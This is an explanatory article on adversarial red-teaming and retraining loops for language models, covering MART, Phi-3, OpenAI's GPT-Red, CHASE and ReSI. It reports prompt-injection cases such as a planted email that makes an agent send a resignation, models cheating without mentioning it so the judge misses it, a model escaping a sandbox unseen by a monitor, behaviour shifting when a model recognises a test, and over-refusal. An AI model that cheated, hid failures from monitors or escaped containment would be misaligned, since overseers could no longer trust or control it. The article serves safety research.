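| Removal step | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |

The input set is far too large to check. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and many conversations are much longer. Answers also depend partly on chance, because a model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. The same prompt may get a refusal one time and a forbidden answer the next, so red teams often repeat an attack and report its success rate.

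PGD is hard to use on text because it works by making small changes to the input, and words are discrete. Most red teams instead write a prompt, read the answer and revise the prompt. An attack model can do the same.

The two kinds of retraining resemble the use of labels and penalties to retrain small networks. In fine-tuning, developers supply a good answer to each prompt, much like a corrected label. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is closer to a penalty because developers need a score for each answer but no correct answer.

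### When the judge is wrong

An aircraft network's satisfaction function is a simple formula, but a judge can make mistakes. If the judge misses a forbidden answer, the failure stays in the model. Some loops also use approved answers as training examples, so the model can learn to repeat failures the judge missed. If the judge flags a harmless answer, retraining discourages that answer and can cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests.

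False alarms become a bigger problem as the model improves. Suppose a judge catches 90% of forbidden answers and wrongly flags 5% of allowed ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag:

| Share of answers that are forbidden | Correct flags | False alarms | False alarms as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 11% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

Late in the loop, most counterexamples could therefore be spurious. Running a small network on the input shows whether a counterexample is real, but checking one for a language model requires a better judge, which usually means asking people.

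A model can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) gave a model no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English prompt were in a non-Latin script. The model could otherwise have evaded the judge by switching languages.

### Two early loops: MART and Phi-3

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated the loop with two copies of LLaMA, a model with 65 billion weights. One copy was the attacker and the other the target. They started from about 1,700 harmful prompts written by hand, and each round went as follows:

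1. The attacker receives prompts that worked before and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers the new prompts, and two judge models score the answers for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
4. The target trains on those of its own answers that scored well on both counts.

Step 4 is an indirect way to remove counterexamples. The target trains mostly on attacks it already handled well, and the method relies on this behaviour generalising to similar prompts. The table shows how often the safety judge found that the target's answers broke the rules.

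| Round | Hand-written test prompts | Test prompts from Anthropic | Attacker's new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4% | 26.7% | – |
| 1 | 15.4% | 15.1% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.2% |

In round 2, the attacker succeeded slightly more often even though the target had become safer on both fixed tests, so the attacker was improving too. Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because only about 10% of attacks worked, which made it hard to collect enough new training data. By then, helpfulness had fallen 3% to 4% since the first round on one test and hardly at all on another.

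Human raters saw a smaller improvement than the judge did. On the hand-written test prompts, they found violations in 17.2% of answers before training and 8.0% after. The judge had counted too many violations at the start and too few at the end. It probably exaggerates the difference between safe and unsafe models in general, because it also counted only about half as many violations as people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those models hadn't been through this training, in which the target might have learned to exploit the judge.

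Microsoft kept people in the loop for its Phi-3 models, which have 3.8 to 14 billion weights. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) calls the process a "break-fix" cycle. The developers fine-tuned a model on safety data, used benchmarks to help choose a candidate, and gave it to an independent red team. The red team tried direct requests, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and longer conversations. Its findings guided the next batch of safety data.

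After several rounds (the number isn't given), the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to prompts the red team had used. Since the red team's findings also shaped the training data, this figure may partly measure how well the cycle fixed known failures. In a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, role-play over several turns still produced harmful content in all four languages tested.

### How OpenAI retrains its agents

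Atlas is an OpenAI web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In one test, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their CEO when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to find such attacks. The attack model proposes an injection, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions from a simulator, and can then revise the injection and try again several times. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks it found, prioritising those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. It published no attack success rates from before or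 after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

In July 2026, OpenAI presented a much larger version of this approach. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attack model by self-play, meaning that the attacker and a group of defender models trained against each other. One step works like this:

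1. Choose a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as an email or a web page) and a goal, such as stealing private data.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it.
3. Automatic checks give zero reward to any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender works on its task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
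6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must also complete its task, so it can't win by doing nothing. In smaller experiments, defenders became more robust when the attacker kept training than when it stayed fixed. Using several defenders also kept the attacker from relying on a few strategies.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of its recent main models. In a copy of a 2025 red-teaming competition, its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also took control of a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and lowered the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

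OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures than the company's best production model from four months earlier. The test was OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injections, where a message in the chat tries to override higher-priority instructions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because the two models may differ in other ways and OpenAI had already used earlier versions of the attacker on previous models.

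How many failures remained depends on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | about 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and task types kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

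The last row shows the hardest test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept entire datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. Some of the remaining failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, but the model clearly handled familiar attacks much better than new ones.

GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks that seek harmful content. New kinds of injection also keep appearing. In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-Red found injections that agents in a simulation copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI plans to train future models against these injections.

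### CHASE, round by round

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran three rounds on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Their attacker, a model with 14 billion weights, rewrites harmful requests to get them past the target's safety training. It sees no examples of known jailbreaks and learns only from its reward:

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

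The first score is zero if the target refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the answer is. The second measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Both range from 0 to 1.

Multiplying the scores prevents an attack from scoring well if it loses the intent of the original request. For example, if the attacker rewrites a harmful request as a harmless one, the target may answer fully, for a bypass score of 0.9 and an intent score of 0.1. The product is 0.09, while the average would be 0.5. Three of the researchers checked the intent judge against their own ratings of 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.84 and an average error of 0.17.

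The attacker and target both train with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. This worked poorly for the target at first because it refused nearly all direct requests and complied with nearly all successful rewrites. The answers to any one prompt therefore got almost the same score, which provided little training signal. The zero gradient at some counterexamples in ReLU networks causes a similar problem. After this stage, the target refused only 48% of the rewrites.

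Markasserithodi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They sampled many of the target's answers to each rewrite and fine-tuned the target on its best refusals. If the target produced no refusal, another model wrote one.

They tested the target on 200 harmful requests with five types of attack that they had not used in training. A refusal gets a harm score of 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer gets 1. The table averages the scores over the two collections the requests came from.

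| Type of attack | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in response to refusals | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Tree search over rewrites | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Persuasion | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Mean** | **0.479** | **0.272** | **0.162** | **0.115** |

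Each round helped less than the one before. Rewriting prompts in response to refusals remained the most effective attack, and after three rounds the target still answered more than half of the rewritten prompts. Translation became slightly more effective than it had been before training.

The source of the counterexamples mattered a lot. When Markasserithodi and colleagues replaced their own attacker's prompts with prompts from the rewriting attack, the harm score for that attack fell by 72% to 87% in a single round. But the mean over all five attacks fell by only 29%, compared with 43% for CHASE, and the persuasion attack worked almost as well as before.

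Over the three rounds, the attacker's average harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 because the answers became vaguer and less convincing. But the share of its prompts that got an answer rose from 51% to 76%, so the defence appears to get worse by that measure.

### Keeping the model from refusing everything

A model can avoid giving forbidden answers by refusing every request, so developers mix harmless prompts into the training and reward the model for answering them. In the setup of Bullwinkel and colleagues, each batch for the defender contains both kinds of prompt. If half the prompts are harmless, a model that refuses everything earns no reward on those and the full reward on the rest, while a model that tells the two kinds apart can earn the full reward on every prompt.

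CHASE uses harmless prompts only in its second stage, where a third of the examples are ordinary questions with helpful answers. After round 1, the target refused none of 100 ordinary test prompts. But it answered only 44% of XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, for instance because they use a violent word in a harmless sense. It answered 96% of the XSTest questions about public figures' privacy but only 8% of those about violence and similar topics in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues explain that the attacker often disguised harmful requests as fiction, so the target learned to refuse fictional requests.

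Its score on a general test of conversation also dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. These side effects are known only for round 1, so the lower harm scores in rounds 2 and 3 may partly reflect even more refusals of harmless prompts.

The Phi-3 models refused between 12% and 26% of the same safe prompts. The one with the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts, 96.5%, also had the highest rate on safe ones. But Llama 3 did better than the medium Phi-3 model on both counts, refusing 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the safe ones, so a model can refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more safe ones. OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it gives no refusal rate.

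Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender lost much less helpfulness than CHASE's did. They also used GRPO, training a defender with 7 billion weights against attackers of two sizes and switching between updating the attacker and the defender every ten steps. The table compares their results with those of AdvGame, an earlier method that trains both models together.

| Training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Safe prompts answered, XSTest | Safe prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
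|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| GRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but one that refused more harmless prompts. No method did best on every test. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the attacker needs prior training, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. When the attacker skipped this training, WildJailbreak attacks on the defender succeeded 32% of the time on average instead of 22%, though results varied widely between runs. The attacker also produced less varied attacks as training went on, which may have left the defender weaker against unfamiliar ones.

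### ReSI: a new training method each round

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, choose the training method again in every round instead of fixing it in advance:

1. Three attack methods collect prompts that draw unsafe answers from the current model.
2. Short trials combine each source of attacks with each of three training methods. These are fine-tuning on pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, fine-tuning on critiques of the model's answers, and reinforcement learning.
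3. Up to two of the best combinations go on to full training, where a language model helps to adjust the data and settings.
4. A candidate passes only if it is safer than the current model. It must also answer harmless prompts and follow instructions almost as well as the original model.
5. The safest candidate that passes becomes the current model. If none passes, the loop stops and keeps the model it has.

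Step 4 compares each candidate with the original model, which keeps the total loss of helpfulness within one fixed limit. If each candidate were instead compared with the model from the previous round and allowed to be two percentage points less helpful, five rounds could lower helpfulness by ten points.

Zheng and colleagues tested the loop on four models. They measured safety with X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation and was not used in training.

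| Model | Accepted rounds | X-Teaming success before | X-Teaming success after | XSTest safe prompts answered before | XSTest safe prompts answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 80.5% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Ministral | 2 | 100% | 27.7% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 98.7% | 37.7% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Safin | 1 | 64.8% | 43.4% | 88.4% | 85.6% |

Qwen and DeepSeek became safer and also answered more harmless prompts. Ministral's side effects were worse. Its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 71% to 66%, and the gate didn't check for that kind of loss.

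The same attack succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, and more often against the three other leading models in the comparison. GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection evidently doesn't extend to every kind of attack.

All four runs of ReSI ended because no new candidate passed the gate. At that point, between 17% and 43% of X-Teaming attacks still succeeded.

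## What does it show when a red team finds no more failures?

When a red team finds no more failures, developers know only that this attacker found nothing that this judge counted as a failure. A sound verifier's final check would rule out every counterexample, but a quiet red team can have several explanations, and more than one can be true at once:

| Explanation | What would help to test it |
|---|---|
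| The failures are gone | No test can confirm this, but ruling out the other explanations makes it more likely |
| The remaining failures are too rare for the search to find | More random tests |
| The attacker keeps trying the same few ideas | A different attacker, or a reward for variety |
| The judge misses the remaining failures | People who check a sample of the answers the judge approved |
| The model behaves better in tests than in real use | Tests that the model can't tell from real use |

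### How common could the remaining failures be?

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of some large collection of prompts, and developers test $n$ prompts drawn independently and at random from it. The chance that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, a clean result rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore

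$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The real rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. The rule works for any kind of failure. After one round of CHASE, for example, the target refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, which is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 3% on such prompts.

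The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and half of these attacks succeed. The overall failure rate is then one in 2,000, and a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 61% chance of finding no failures. The limit of 0.3% would be correct, but the developers could not use it to judge how the model handles attacks.

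A red team's own prompts don't fit the rule either, because they aren't independent. If an attack model writes 1,000 prompts by varying each of 20 ideas 50 ways, and the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the developers have in effect run only 20 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 14% instead of 0.3%.

Repeating the test after every round of retraining also makes it more likely that some round will find no failures by chance. Suppose retraining achieves nothing and the failure rate stays at $3/n$. Each round of $n$ tests has a 5% chance of finding no failures, so the chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds is 40%. Developers who stop at the first round without failures should test the final model again on fresh prompts before they quote an upper limit on its failure rate.

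### Attackers that narrow their search

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attacker's prompts became less varied during training. Two studies from November 2026 measured this effect.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) ran the same 12-round training three times, with an attacker of 14 billion weights and a small defender, Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. The attacker was rewarded when a judge model classified its attack as successful, but not for varying its attacks. After each update, the attacker generated eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. Another model converted each attack into a list of numbers, and Tava measured the average distance between the lists for attacks that made the same request.

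By the end, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39% in the three runs. Before training, the attacker's first attempt worked against the original defender for at most 4% of the requests, and afterwards it worked for 58% to 85%. Someone tracking only the success rate could therefore miss the loss of variety.

Part of the fall occurred because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to be closer together on this measure. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the fall was 28% to 32%. The decision to stop after 12 rounds was also made after looking at the results, which can make them seem more certain than they are.

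Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. CHASE's attacker also often used fiction.

In a follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training, with only one run of each:

| | Both models train | Defender stays fixed | Both train, attacker at half the learning rate |
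|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in variety after 12 attacker updates | 11% | 50% | under 1% |
| Fall in variety after 24 attacker updates | 45% | 48% | 30% |
| Attacks with the most common four-word opening, last four updates | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

When both models trained at the normal rate, the most common opening accounted for 7% to 16% of valid attacks between the seventh and eleventh updates. By the end, 83% to 88% of valid attacks began with the same four words.

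The attacks narrowed sooner when the defender stayed fixed, so the narrowing doesn't require a changing defender. Tava considers the reward a more likely cause. Attacks with the common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than others, so rewarding only success would make that opening more common. No run tested this by changing the reward.

Late in the run where both models trained normally, attacks with the common opening worked 62% of the time and those with other openings 52%, but the attacker had almost stopped using the others. If the defender had then learned to refuse the common pattern, the red team might have stopped finding failures even though many other attacks still worked.

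When the experiment ended, 57% to 65% of the attacker's training prompts still succeeded, perhaps because each defender update was very short. The two studies therefore show that attackers narrow their search, but not that this narrowing has ever caused a red team to stop finding failures.

The differences between the three versions are also uncertain. Two of the runs had identical settings for the first two updates, yet the variety of their attacks, measured as a percentage of its starting level, already differed by 16 points. Attacks that shared an opening and made the same request still had few other three-word phrases in common.

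Developers could reward attacks for differing from earlier ones, use several attackers, or train against several defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Real attackers can still try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of the defences they studied failed once attackers adapted to them. Many of the defences had seemed almost unbreakable against fixed or weak attacks.

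### Failures that the judge misses

The rule of three assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{sn}.$$

MART's judge found about half as many violations as people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. With a judge like that, 1,000 tests with no detected failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

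This correction works only if the judge misses failures at random. If it misses every failure of one kind, $s$ is zero for that kind, and no number of tests can put an upper limit on how often it occurs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, faced this problem when it used a monitor to count how often models cheat in its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

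Retraining can make the problem worse. It rewards whatever the judge approves, so a model can improve its score by failing less or by failing in ways the judge doesn't detect. For example, if the judge detects cheating only when the model mentions it, the model can score better by cheating without mentioning it.

A judge can also miss failures because it sees too little. In one experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The results for the weakest sandbox appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier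 models.

These numbers come from an unusual situation in which the model had its safeguards turned off and refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a red team relying on it would have missed almost half of the attempts in the weakest sandbox.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

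This figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic tried to measure something closer to that by examining the model's internal activity during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model classified 43% of the audit transcripts as cases where Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this influenced an important choice. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

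A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, measured the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. It made little difference on the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

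According to the post, these results are very tentative, and they come from a single task. But if a red team's prompts had the same effect as that line, the team would miss about four in five of the failures that occur without the line.

An aircraft network can't have this problem, because it receives the same five numbers in a test as in flight and computes the same scores from them. A language model also gives the same probabilities for the same text, but test prompts often contain clues that real prompts don't. Developers can reduce this difference by building tests from real conversations. They can also add or remove obvious clues to see whether the failure rate changes.

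### Why developers still run the loop

The loop can be worthwhile even if it never removes every failure, because attackers need more attempts to succeed. If half of an attacker's attempts succeed, the attacker needs two on average. If only 1% succeed, the average is 100, which gives the developer many more chances to notice the attempts and block the account.

Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. They could still break every system they tested in some way. The increase reflects all of the developers' safeguards, so it doesn't show how much retraining contributed.

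The added difficulty of finding an attack matters less once someone has found one that works, because other people can copy it. Developers therefore have to keep looking for attacks after release and respond quickly to new ones.

Held-out attacks, which developers keep out of training, show whether a model has learned anything beyond the attacks it trained on. CHASE's target model became much less harmful under four of the five held-out attack types, which is better evidence of general improvement than its results against CHASE's own attacker. Held-out attacks also exposed a weakness in GPT-5.6 that GPT-Red's direct injections had not.

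Held-out attacks stop being useful once developers retrain on them or repeatedly choose the model version that does best on them. Developers then need a new set. Any held-out set should also include whole types of attack that the training left out, since new prompts of a familiar type test much less.

### Formal guarantees for language models

No one has proved that a leading language model will never give a forbidden answer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The formal guarantees available in 2025 and 2026 cover small networks that work alongside a language model, or the software around it. For example, the proofs for the sentence classifiers from the 2026 verification competition don't cover the language model that supplies their inputs.

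A safety filter that checks prompts before they reach the model can also have a provable guarantee, though a narrow one. Suppose the filter checks each prompt in full, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and rejects the prompt if any of these 21 versions looks harmful. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter recognises, one of the versions will be the original request, so the filter will reject the prompt.

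With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{100}$ possible endings of 20 tokens, and this argument covers them all. But it doesn't cover a longer ending, a request in different words, or a harmful request that the filter never recognised. The filter will also reject more harmless prompts, because it checks 21 versions of each prompt and rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful.

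Developers can get a broader guarantee by limiting what an agent can do. If separate software blocks every email to an address the user hasn't approved, no prompt injection can make the agent send one there, even if it fools the model. Developers can check that software with ordinary methods because it doesn't depend on the language model's weights. The guarantee doesn't cover the text of the emails, so the agent could still send something harmful to an approved address.
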